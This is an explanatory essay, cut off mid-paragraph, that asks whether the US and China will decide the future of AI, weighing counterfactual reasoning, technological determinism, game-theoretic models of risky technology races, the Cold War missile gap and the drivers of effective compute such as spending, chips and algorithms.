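# Will great powers decide the future of AI? State choices, technology trends and the limits of foresight

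## What would it mean for great powers to decide the future of AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that can do work that once required human thought. Most of the political interest in it now concerns general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can write text, produce working software, answer scientific questions and operate a computer. A handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the strongest of these systems. The US and Chinese governments both treat the technology as a source of national power. According to AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*, the conventional wisdom in AI policy is that the choices of the United States, and perhaps of China, matter above all else.

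The statement that great powers will decide the future of AI is a claim about causes, and it could be wrong in more than one way. AI might develop in much the same way whatever governments choose. Companies might make the important choices. Or the outcome may depend on discoveries and accidents that nobody can foresee.

A great power is a state strong enough to affect the whole international system. Scholars disagree about the exact criteria, but most include military strength, economic weight and diplomatic reach. For AI, the candidates are the United States, China and Russia, though Russia's place is doubtful. The usual alternative to explaining events by great powers is to explain them by trends, which are sustained changes that many actors produce but none directs, such as the long growth in computing power.

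### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Building one takes chips, data, algorithms, skilled people and a lot of electricity. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Developers first collect and clean an immense number of examples from across the internet. In pre-training, they run these examples through a neural network, a web of connected processing units. Whenever the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, known as weights. Pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers reward the model for good outputs, penalise bad ones, and train it further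 on particular subjects. Finally, they build a product around the model, release it and keep updating it. Since early 2025, a growing share of the improvement has come from post-training and from letting a model compute for longer before it answers, so chips matter after training as well as during it.

States can intervene at several of these points. Compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, is the easiest to control because so few firms supply it. Weymouth (2025), in *Digital Disintegration*, puts Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre AI chips at 92 percent. Nvidia designs its chips and other firms manufacture them. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) finds that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. A government with influence over Nvidia and TSMC can affect AI developers everywhere through export controls, rules that forbid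 or license sales abroad. Governments can also influence electricity and data centres through permits, data through copyright and privacy law, and the supply of skilled people partly through visas. The number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen 89 percent since 2017, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). Algorithms are the hardest input to control because ideas can leave the country in published papers or with the people who know them.

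Finished models also spread. Anyone can download and run the internal parameters of an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall them after release. Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of a more capable one, works even when the stronger model's weights are secret. Some researchers have distilled strong abilities into a model with as few as 1,000 examples. Because distillation needs a better model to copy, it cannot push the frontier forward by itself, but it can shorten the lag between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and a follower's matching it.

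In 2026 the United States and China are well ahead of other countries in AI. The Next Web (2026) counted 50 notable models from American companies in 2025 and 30 from Chinese ones, and by March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese model by less than three percent. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Adam Segal names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the largest sources of AI innovation, with private spending far above the US government's civilian AI research budget. Segal argues that in China the Communist Party is clearly in charge of its relationship with firms. Europe, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea each hope to control part of the supply chain, and researchers at Chatham House, a London policy institute, think the market may yet become multipolar. Russia is far behind, although President Vladimir Putin once said that the leader in AI would rule the world.

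### Five outcomes

"The future of AI" is too broad to attribute to anyone. Dividing it into five outcomes helps, because a government may have strong control over one and almost none over another.

Pace is how fast capabilities advance. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported in a newsletter that about 1,337 people had asked the US government, in a signed statement, to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories included senior staff of the major Western AI companies. If such tools existed and a government used them to slow the companies down by a year, it would have changed the pace of AI development.

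What kind of AI gets built is a separate question. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) describe a choice between agents that take over entire jobs and tools that help people do them, though they think this choice is an illusion, for reasons discussed below. Distribution refers to who has the technology. By Segal's figures, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI chip cluster performance in May 2025, China had 15 percent, and all other countries shared the remaining 10 percent.

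Use covers what people do with AI systems, especially in war. The US military used Anthropic's model Claude to support operations in Iran in the same period that the company and the Pentagon clashed over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Rules constrain developers and users. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most capable models. Most of these commitments are voluntary, but a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of them into law.

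Together, the five make up the trajectory of AI. A state could fail to slow the technology at all and still determine which armies have it first.

### The counterfactual test

The counterfactual test of whether a government's decision mattered is to ask how different the outcome would have been if the government had chosen otherwise. Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, argued that researchers who cannot run experiments can check a causal claim in only two ways, by imagining the case without the supposed cause or by finding similar real cases that lack it. AI has only one history so far, so researchers must rely mostly on imagined cases, with some help from the histories of other technologies.

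One of Fearon's examples comes from Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international politics, who argued that nuclear weapons were not why two powers dominated the world during the Cold War. Waltz reasoned that the United States and the Soviet Union would have far surpassed every other state in military strength even if nobody had ever split the atom.

Fearon calls it a serious weakness of the method that nobody can observe what would have happened. Fearon's modest remedy is for people who argue this way to make the imagined case explicit and defend it. For AI, that means naming the actor, the other decision it could realistically have taken, the outcome in question and the date at which to assess it. "American policy shaped AI" specifies none of these. "Had Washington not restricted chip sales in a given year, Chinese developers would have trained larger models by 2026" is at least specific enough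 to debate.

Few policies guarantee a result, so the test has to account for probabilities. In the philosopher David Lewis's probabilistic version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), an outcome depends causally on a government's decision if the outcome would have been much less likely without it. A policy that raises the chance of a result from 10 percent to 60 percent has a large effect, even if the result never occurs.

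A harder case is one in which someone else would have brought about the same outcome. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Much of the argument about AI concerns cases like this. If an American company builds a system that a Chinese company would have built eight months later, the American company caused it to exist, but abstaining would only have delayed it by eight months. The second fact matters more to anyone choosing a policy.

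The eight months do matter, though. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett imagined a forest that would have burned in January, except that December rain put the fire off until February. We would ordinarily say that the rain caused the delay but not the fire. Like the rain, governments often change when something happens without causing it. They can have three distinct effects: bringing about something that would otherwise not have happened, changing the date of something that was coming anyway, and changing who ends up with it.

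Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company in one country reaches a valuable capability in month 0, and a rival country's developers would match it in month 8. The first country's government bans the sale of advanced chips to the rival, which delays the match to month 14.

| | Without the ban | With the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Leader has the capability | Month 0 | Month 0 |
| Rival matches it | Month 8 | Month 14 |
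| Time the leader holds it alone | 8 months | 14 months |
| Who has it in month 24 | Both | Both |

A short delay can greatly affect who has a technology, and when, without changing what is eventually developed. At month 10, the ban leaves one army with the capability where there would have been two. By month 24, both countries have the same technology, so someone who looks only at that month will conclude that the ban did nothing. Some effects of the extra six months may also outlast them. Foreign governments that needed a supplier in month 10 had only one to choose from, and if they built their ministries and hospitals around its systems, they may not switch when a second appears.

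This conclusion assumes that the rival eventually catches up. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, 2026), a *Foreign Affairs* essay co-written by former US national security adviser Jake Sullivan, considers the case where it does not. If AI reaches the stage of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the research that produces the next AI, even a narrow lead could prove decisive, and at the extreme the follower would never catch up. The six months would then determine who has the most advanced systems at all. The same ban would therefore matter enormously or moderately depending on whether the technology works this way, which nobody controls.

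### Four answers

Stephen Walt, who teaches international relations at Harvard, expects states to remain more powerful than technology companies. In a *Foreign Policy* column, excerpted in the Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won’t Remake the Global Order* (2021), he points out that governments write and enforce the laws companies operate under, and that only governments control the legitimate use of force. The Chinese firm Huawei suddenly could not get chips because a government blocked the sales. This is good evidence that a state can hurt a company, but weaker evidence that states decide where the technology goes, since a state can badly damage one firm without changing what engineers elsewhere discover.

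Barnett and colleagues hold nearly the opposite view. They argue that technology and competition decide the future of AI, and that policy only delays it. Their main evidence is simultaneous invention. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult found the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886, working an ocean apart and unaware of each other. Engineers in Britain and Germany ran the first jet engines within weeks of each other in 1937. If inventions appear as soon as their prerequisites exist, no single inventor or government is necessary. Nuclear power is a possible objection, because regulation did hold it back. Barnett and colleagues respond that coal and gas could replace nuclear power, whereas nuclear weapons had no substitute, and states built them despite efforts to stop their spread. They argue that AI is more like nuclear weapons than nuclear power.

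They write for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends with an invitation to apply for jobs there, so they have an interest in readers believing that their product is inevitable. Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that people can steer technology by advancing some kinds ahead of others. Mechanize's interest doesn't refute the argument, but one of the essay's own examples shows the argument's limits. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The telephone would have arrived without Bell, but he got the patent, partly because of the order of the filings. Simultaneous invention is strong evidence about whether a technology will exist and roughly when, but poor evidence about who will own it, what they will do with it or under which laws. Michael Horowitz, quoted in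 TRENDS Research & Advisory's *The AI Technology Race and Great Power Rivalry*, argues that the effect of a new technology often depends at least as much on how people and organisations use it as on the technology itself.

Others look to companies. The political analyst Ian Bremmer coined "technopolar" to describe a world in which a few technology firms hold powers that used to belong to states. In *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, he recalls that Elon Musk's company SpaceX kept Ukraine online in 2022 through its Starlink satellites, and that Musk later refused to extend coverage for a strike near Crimea, against the Pentagon's wishes. The case bears on AI only by analogy, but AI developers also set their own terms. Weymouth notes that OpenAI decides through its licences who may use its most advanced systems and how. Neither writer thinks companies have simply won. Bremmer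 now describes a hybrid, with very powerful firms in the United States and firms under tight state control in China. Weymouth reads export controls and bans on foreign platforms as attempts by states to take authority back.

The remaining position is that the outcome is too uncertain to say who or what will decide it. This position rests on a distinction between risk and deep uncertainty. An insurer who covers ten thousand houses against fire faces risk, because past records give a usable probability even though nobody knows which house will burn. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which experts or interested parties do not know, or cannot agree on, how the main forces in a system are related, what probabilities to use, or how to value the possible results. AI fits this definition fairly well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*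 says that progress between now and 2030 could plausibly stall, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically.

Sullivan and Feldman build their whole approach on three questions. Will AI advance to superintelligence, meaning AI that far outpaces humans, or level off for a long period? Are breakthroughs easy or hard to copy? Is China racing for the frontier, or waiting to imitate? Two possible answers to each question give eight possible worlds, and the same American decision matters more in some than in others. If superintelligence is possible, copying is hard and China is racing, they expect Washington to tighten chip controls as far as it can enforce them. The controls become essentially useless if copying is easy because China has developed its own line of chips, but they still delay China somewhat if it copies through theft or distillation.

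Governments can still make reasoned policy choices without knowing which of the eight worlds they will face. Computing power, basic research, skilled people and energy look valuable in most of them. Washington also has some influence over which world it gets, since tighter export controls can make American breakthroughs harder to copy.

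## Does rivalry between states leave them any real choice?

Even if simultaneous invention shows that a technology will appear sooner or later, governments don't have to use it. If none of them did, it would change very little. The usual reply is that no government dares to hold back, because a rival would adopt the technology and pull ahead. If that is right, great powers constantly make decisions about AI but have little room to decide differently.

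The reply is a version of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and societies adapt to it. The French writer Jacques Ellul thought that people do choose, but under pressure to adopt whatever works best. Lewis Mumford, an American critic, described humans as cogs supporting "the Machine". A later generation of sociologists and historians rejected determinism and argued that societies shape their technologies, a view called social constructivism. They studied how particular technologies developed and found people with interests and ideologies competing over designs, many of which failed. The form of the bicycle, for example, was not settled in advance.

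Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, began his doctorate in a constructivist department, where his teachers taught him that determinism was a straw man. He thought they had dismissed something real. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he said that close-up methods suit the study of decisions but cannot explain patterns that last for centuries.

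### How competition could force a choice

In 2015 Dafoe proposed a mechanism for those patterns, which he called military–economic adaptationism. He argued that technology makes a change possible, but military and economic competition forces societies to make it. At first nobody has to use a new technology. Then one group uses it and becomes richer or stronger, and its neighbours must copy it or lose resources to it. After enough rounds, the societies that remain are mostly those that adopted what worked, whether or not their members wanted to live that way.

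Dafoe's best case is Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for roughly 250 years, gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns. By his account, the country lost the technology. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon and promised to come back with more ships. After fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could from the West. By the 1940s Japan was fighting the United States and Britain for control of Asia.

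The first step of the argument is hard to dispute, but the second depends on the technology. Declining steamships gives a country's enemies an opening in a way that declining television does not. The third step requires that rivals actually put pressure on the country. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, pointed out that the sea protected Japan while it went without guns, and that a kingdom on the Asian steppe could not have done so for as long. Wiblin also doubted that a nuclear-armed Britain chooses its housing policy out of fear of a French invasion. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined a great deal, but he thinks the fear of losing ground to an adversary still influences domestic politics.

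The last step, in which competition eliminates the societies that refuse, now rarely happens. Conquest is uncommon, and a country can fall far behind and still exist. Japan itself changed its policy rather than disappearing. Dafoe answers that people anticipate the penalty. Governments imagine losing a war and reform before one starts, much as engineers test a wing in a wind tunnel to avoid crashing a plane. This is plausible, but it makes the argument depend on how leaders imagine the competition, and they may be wrong about it.

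Dafoe thinks determinism better explains what happens over long periods and among many competing states, while constructivism better explains single decisions. He compares constructivists to scientists who explain waves by wind and thrown rocks, then dismiss a colleague for noticing that the water rises and falls with the Moon. The difference in scale matters for AI because most of the argument is about the next few years or decades. Dafoe's theory is consistent with two centuries without guns, and it would also be consistent with a government holding AI back for ten years.

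### Does competition speed up adoption?

If Dafoe is right, states should adopt new technology faster when they have more to fear from each other. Milner and Solstad tested this in *Technological Change and the International System*. They tracked the use of twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. Their study covers the adoption of technology, not its invention.

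To measure competition, they used system concentration, an index that rises when a few states hold a larger share of the world's population, military strength, steel production and energy use. They assumed that states compete harder when power is spread out, and checked this against records of wars, disputes and military spending. Then they compared each technology's growth within each country over time, controlling for war, civil war, regime type and how widely nearby countries used the technology.

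When concentration fell by a typical amount (one standard deviation, from 0.28 to 0.24), technology use per person grew by 5.6 percent a year instead of 4.26 percent. This increase of nearly a third was larger than the estimated effect of war or a change of regime. Past changes in concentration also helped predict later changes in adoption, but the reverse was not true.

Their example is Sweden, whose legislature had rejected state funding for railways for more than a quarter of a century. Soon after the Crimean War broke out in October 1853, more than a thousand miles away, the legislature approved large public investments in railways. Johan August Gripenstedt, later the finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. Swedes already knew that trains could carry troops, so the change did not come from a new discovery. By the early 1870s Sweden was spending almost 15 percent of government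 revenue on building railways.

The evidence is weaker than the sample size suggests. The main test uses 82,567 observations, but concentration has only one value per year, the same for every country. That leaves 188 yearly values, and neighbouring years resemble each other. Milner and Solstad still find the link when they run the test on yearly world averages, but two series that change slowly can rise and fall together for reasons that nobody has measured. Steel and energy use are also partly results of adopting technology, though the finding holds without them.

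*War Interaction Capacity and the Structures of State Systems* questions whether outside threats drive rulers to extract more resources, since rulers with rivals at home want as much as they can get, however strong or weak foreign competition is.

Milner and Solstad acknowledge two limits that are more serious for AI. They found no link between concentration and the invention of the twenty technologies they studied, so their study offers little evidence about who advances the frontier. They also think their theory may fit less well for cutting-edge technology, such as the machines used to make chips, because a few dominant states can keep it from everyone else. Leading AI chips are also this kind of technology.

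### What a state gains by adopting

A state that feels compelled to adopt AI must still choose how to adopt it. Ding and Dafoe (2023) argue in *Engines of power* that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity and the computer, one that keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere and has its full effect only after other things change around it. Such technologies strengthen an army late and indirectly, through hundreds of applications and a more productive economy. The armies that gain most are those that can draw on civilian engineers, factories and power systems.

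They test this by comparing electricity with the submarine, which arrived in the same period but had few uses. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but its electrical industry was weak and it never electrified its forces as thoroughly as Britain did. It kept up in submarines, though. One pair of technologies is weak evidence for a general law, but the comparison makes it harder to blame the gap on Russian military culture, which would have hampered submarines as well.

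Michael Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) puts more weight on organisations, using the aircraft carrier as an example. Britain's navy invented the carrier in 1918 but, because it was the best in the world with battleships, saw it as a base for planes that would spot targets for them. The American and Japanese navies used it as a floating airfield and transformed naval warfare. Rivalry may push every navy to have carriers, but officers still have to work out how to use them.

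The two accounts differ on who benefits. Horowitz thought that if military AI stays close to commercial AI, it could spread quickly and narrow the gap between armies. Ding and Dafoe reply that having a technology, such as a dynamo, doesn't mean an army has adopted it widely, and that strong militaries with strong civilian industries may pull further ahead. Horowitz also allowed that the cost of computing might be too high for all but the richest. Only the richest can now afford to build frontier models, but open-weight models could still spread quickly among those who only want to use them.

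If Ding and Dafoe are right about the delay, a state that hesitates falls behind its rivals slowly. A government probably loses little by waiting a year to buy an AI weapon, but if it neglects its engineers and power grid for twenty years, it will struggle to repair the damage in a crisis. States under pressure to adopt AI therefore still have a good deal of freedom over which systems they adopt and when, unless AI research itself speeds up enough to shorten the delay.

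### When racing pays

The claim that states must race is easier to check with an example, using invented numbers. Suppose two states are developing a powerful but risky technology. Each can race, by cutting back on safety, or hold back. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one races, it finishes first 90 percent of the time. A winner that raced has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster that harms both states, while a winner that held back never causes one.

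Finishing first safely is worth 100 to a state, and a disaster is worth 0. A state values its rival's safe success at 10 if the rivalry is bitter and at 50 if it is milder. A bitter rival that races alone therefore expects 0.9 × 0.7 × 100 from its own success plus 0.1 × 10 from the other side's, for a total of 64.

| What one state can expect | Bitter rivals | Milder rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 55 | 75 |
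| It races, the other holds back | 64 | 68 |
| It holds back, the other races | 16.3 | 41.5 |
| Both race | 38.5 | 52.5 |

For bitter rivals, racing is better whatever the other side does. If the other side holds back, a state gets 64 by racing and 55 by holding back. If the other side races, it gets 38.5 by racing and 16.3 by holding back. So both race and get 38.5 each, when each could have had 55 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it is usually what people mean when they say a country has no choice.

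Milder rivals are in a different game, in which each side does better by matching the other. If one side holds back, for example, the other scores 75 by holding back too and 68 by racing. Either mutual restraint or a mutual race can therefore last. A state should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than 61 percent likely to do the same.

Fear of the technology can lead states to hold back, just as goodwill can. If the chance that racing ends in disaster is 50 percent instead of 30 percent, even a bitter rival does better by matching restraint (55) than by racing alone (46). *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a formal study of risky technology races, reports a similar result for states that are behind. When hostility is moderate or the trailing state is not very capable, that state leaves the risky technology alone unless it catches up with the leader.

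### What each side knows

In the simple game, both sides know how strong they are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models what happens when they don't. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 to 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity.

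Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount, ε, raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e, the safety level times the enmity. The cut also adds a risk of disaster of ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which with n equal teams is 1/n of them. The gain and the added risk balance at s = μ/(en), and if that figure exceeds 1, teams choose full safety. With two teams, full enmity and μ at 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so half of all races end in disaster. With five teams, 80 percent do.

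The formulas for the other cases give these risks for two teams, again with μ at 1:

| What the teams know | Full enmity (e = 1) | Half enmity (e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% |

Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous here because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. When everyone's capability is public, how much caution the leader can take depends on its lead over the second team, and a narrow lead allows almost none. AI in 2026 is closer to this situation than it was in 2013 because companies publish test results, though they also keep some models to themselves. The narrow gap between the best American and Chinese models would worry Armstrong and colleagues.

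Their model makes the very strong assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced it with a lottery weighted by performance. A parameter they call decisiveness sets how much a lead improves a state's odds. With a performance lead of 0.2, a state wins 55 percent of the time when decisiveness is 1 and 88 percent when it is 10. Races with higher decisiveness are usually more dangerous.

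This changes the advice about sharing information. States that learn about each other may find that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge makes the race safer than private knowledge does, unless decisiveness is high. They expect decisiveness to be high when a technology refines an existing one, and low when researchers must search widely for something that works. Whether being open with a rival about AI makes the race safer therefore depends partly on how much of the remaining work is refinement, and researchers disagree about that.

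The atomic bomb project shows how ignorance of a rival's progress can push a state to take risks. Edward Teller, one of the project's physicists, feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged delay for more calculations. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the decision to continue partly to American uncertainty about German progress. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to act, later said he would have done nothing to support the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

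### The missile gap

A decade later Americans made a similar mistake about the Soviet Union. In October 1957 the Soviets launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket built as an intercontinental missile. American intelligence soon estimated that they could have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. President Eisenhower had seen photographs from spy planes and doubted that there was a "missile gap", but he could not explain why without revealing the flights. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960 and, once in office, sped up the Minuteman and Polaris missile programmes.

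In September 1961, American analysts used pictures from the first spy satellites to cut their estimate of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers to between 10 and 25. The United States was ahead but kept building, and by 1967 it had 1,054 intercontinental missiles on land and 656 more missiles on submarines. The Soviet Union responded with its own build-up and had overtaken the American land-based force by about 1970.

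The missile gap differs from the races in the formal models because both sides were building more of a weapon they already knew how to make. Even so, a mistaken belief about a rival led to real weapons, and then to a real rival. It is less clear how much of the American force resulted from the error, because Washington corrected the estimate long before it finished building. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary at the time, said in 1967 that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal had it known more about Soviet plans. McNamara had reasons to put it that way, but his testimony is unusually direct because he set the size of the force.

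### Who makes the competition?

Constructivists can cite the missile gap as support for their view. Khrushchev's boasts and Kennedy's speeches helped create the race that each side then described as forced on it. Constructivists make the same complaint about AI: if officials and executives keep saying that ever more powerful systems are inevitable, citizens stop asking for anything else and a choice begins to seem unavoidable. Dotson (2015) connects determinism's antidemocratic slant with Silicon Valley's case for "permissionless innovation". *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* adds that one side's reasonable hedging can look like aggression to the other, so leaders may intensify a race without meaning to.

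Dafoe replies that false hope also does harm, because people who want to change history will waste their effort if they don't know where the system will resist change. The table for bitter rivals partly supports him. The race consists entirely of the states' choices, but neither state can escape it alone, because the one that holds back falls from 38.5 to 16.3. Pointing out that people created the race therefore doesn't help a leader who has to decide this year.

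But human choices also partly determine the numbers in that table. Armstrong and colleagues note that nations can reduce enmity by building trust or working on joint projects, and better evidence about the dangers can change what a government expects from racing. A small state has to take most of this as given. Sweden could do nothing about the Crimean War, and Japan did not invite Perry. The United States and China are each the main source of the pressure on the other, so "competition leaves us no choice" is a weaker excuse for them than it was for Sweden.

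## How much AI progress would happen without government decisions?

Rivalry may make governments want AI, but companies build the frontier models, and in the United States they do it mostly with private money. How much of the progress since 2020 would still have happened if every government had kept its ordinary laws on property, tax and contracts but had never made a decision aimed at AI? This is easier to judge if we split that progress into parts.

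Researchers define effective compute as the amount a company spends on training a model, multiplied by how much computing each dollar buys and how much the company gets out of each unit of computing. Better methods count the same as extra chips, so a developer that learns to reach the same result with half the computing has doubled its effective compute without buying anything.

### Measuring the drivers

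The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the non-profit research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026. Epoch AI estimates each model's training compute and tracks the trend among the top five. Some estimates are rough because companies often keep the numbers secret, and Epoch AI gives a 90 percent interval of fourfold to sixfold growth a year.

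Most of the growth in compute comes from higher spending, as the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year. By Epoch's quarterly calculations, the chip performance that the average dollar buys has risen 49 percent a year since 2023, after inflation. It barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, close to the fivefold annual growth in compute, though the figures cover different periods and the match may be partly luck.

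Some of the extra spending pays for running the same chips longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* attributes about a third of the growth in training compute to longer runs. On current trends, training runs would reach a year in length around 2029, and much longer runs look unlikely.

Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public training recipes and datasets, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, and compared them on ten fairly easy tests. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the compute needed fell by a factor of about 44 in six years, or 1.9 a year. But their largest runs used 10<sup>19</sup>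 operations, about fifty million times fewer than Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, a frontier model from 2025, and they could test only published methods.

### Effective compute in one example

One row of this table shows a developer that starts with an effective compute of 1 and follows all three trends. Each of the other rows holds one driver constant.

| | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
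|---|---|---|
| All three trends continue (3.5 × 1.49 × 1.9) | 9.9× | 98× |
| Spending stays flat | 2.8× | 8× |
| Chips stop improving | 6.7× | 44× |
| Algorithms stop improving | 5.2× | 27× |

Spending is the largest source of growth in effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, which is appropriate because the factors multiply, it accounts for 55 percent of the growth, algorithms for 28 percent and chips for 17 percent. The small experiments may understate algorithmic progress at the frontier. If algorithmic efficiency there triples each year, effective compute grows nearly sixteenfold annually, and spending still accounts for 46 percent of that growth.

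The multiplication assumes the drivers are independent, but they are not. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help only in large training runs. In his invented example, one design saves about 10 percent at a small scale and makes training four times as efficient at a scale 100,000 times larger. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. So if spending stopped growing, algorithmic progress would probably slow too, and the eightfold figure in the table is too high.

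### Which drivers can a government reach?

A government has much more power to reduce spending on AI than to increase it. It can deny data centres power or forbid large training runs, but it now spends far less on AI than companies do. Segal reports that Washington put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research and development in the 2025 fiscal year, while American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, 33 times as much. By 2026 capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI.

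These figures are not directly comparable, because the trillion covers chips, buildings and equipment and includes spending outside the United States, while the $3.3 billion leaves out military research. But the gap is too large for these differences to explain. If Congress had doubled the civilian research budget and spent all the new money on data centres, it would have added about 0.3 percent to the trillion. Segal quotes researchers at OpenAI who thought it plausible in February 2026 that private spending on advanced AI exceeded the military research budgets of nearly every country.

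Governments have more say over who buys chips than over how quickly chips improve. If the US government bars one group of customers, Nvidia still has good reason to design a better chip for the rest. A war over Taiwan could slow that improvement, because it would threaten TSMC's factories.

Governments have less control over algorithms than over the other drivers of AI progress. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider a rule that would temporarily stop companies from training stronger base models. Unless the rule also covered research, companies would keep finding better methods without using them. Someone could steal those methods, and a company that left the agreement could quickly return to near the old trend. Larsen and colleagues would still welcome the rule, because the delay is useful even if companies later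 recover some of the lost progress.

Copyright and privacy law may matter more than they seem to, since Patel and Han trace about two-thirds of the efficiency gain, on a logarithmic scale, to data. Rules that depend on the size of a training run may matter less, since a threshold chosen to catch the frontier in 2023 would have missed much of it three years later. President Biden's 2023 order, which President Trump later revoked, required developers to report runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer operations than that, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

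### The case for a larger state role

All of this takes the starting point in 2020 for granted, and governments did a lot to create it. Segal credits public funding with driving the discoveries behind nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet. The internet later supplied most of the text that developers use to train language models. Public grants, notably in Canada, also kept research on neural networks going through years when few companies wanted it.

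The chip industry had similar help. In the early 1960s, NASA's Apollo programme and the Air Force's Minuteman missile programme bought a large share of the first integrated circuits, when most commercial customers found them too expensive. The missile race in which Washington misjudged Soviet strength therefore helped pay for the technology that led to today's AI chips, although nobody in Washington was planning for such chips.

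Computer makers would presumably have bought integrated circuits once the price fell, so the military orders, including those for the Minuteman missile, probably helped the industry develop sooner rather than making it possible. A delay of a few years in the 1960s could still have delayed AI by a few years, but policy choices today can't change that history. It shows that states can matter enormously to a technology at an early stage, when private buyers are scarce, whereas AI in 2026 has many private buyers.

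Immigration policy is one decision governments still face. Segal notes that China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, while the United States attracts the most talented. If Washington turned more of them away, many would do similar work elsewhere. This would mainly affect which country has the best systems, though progress would slow somewhat if the researchers had fewer chips or weaker colleagues in their new jobs.

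Energy permits affect pace more directly. Companies can build a data centre that draws a gigawatt, roughly the demand of a million American homes, in about two years. If slower permits everywhere added six months, developers would reach every level of compute six months late. With compute growing fivefold a year, they would have less than half as much on any given date as they otherwise would. If only one country slowed its permits, companies could build some of their data centres in others.

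Governments may affect AI progress most through what investors expect them to do. Investors in a data centre are betting that the law will let them use it for years, and many also hope for government customers. A credible threat to license or ban frontier training would make that bet worse before any law passed, so some of the progress that seems to happen without government depends on governments deciding not to stop it. It is hard to know how much of the trillion dollars depends on such expectations, because nobody can observe the same investors under a more hostile government. But spending is the biggest driver in the table and the most sensitive to beliefs about the future.

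Private investment also has limits. The world's new AI computing capacity grows about 2.5 times a year, half as fast as the compute used in a frontier training run. The leading companies have sustained that faster growth by taking a growing share of the world's chips. As their share rises, Epoch AI expects their compute growth to depend more on how fast the industry can make chips, which could slow progress even without regulation.

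### How quickly capability spreads

Open-weight models give some idea of how long a lead lasts when followers can use downloaded models without anyone's permission. Epoch AI compared them with closed models on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available that day and looked for the last date on which the world's leading model had not been significantly better than it.

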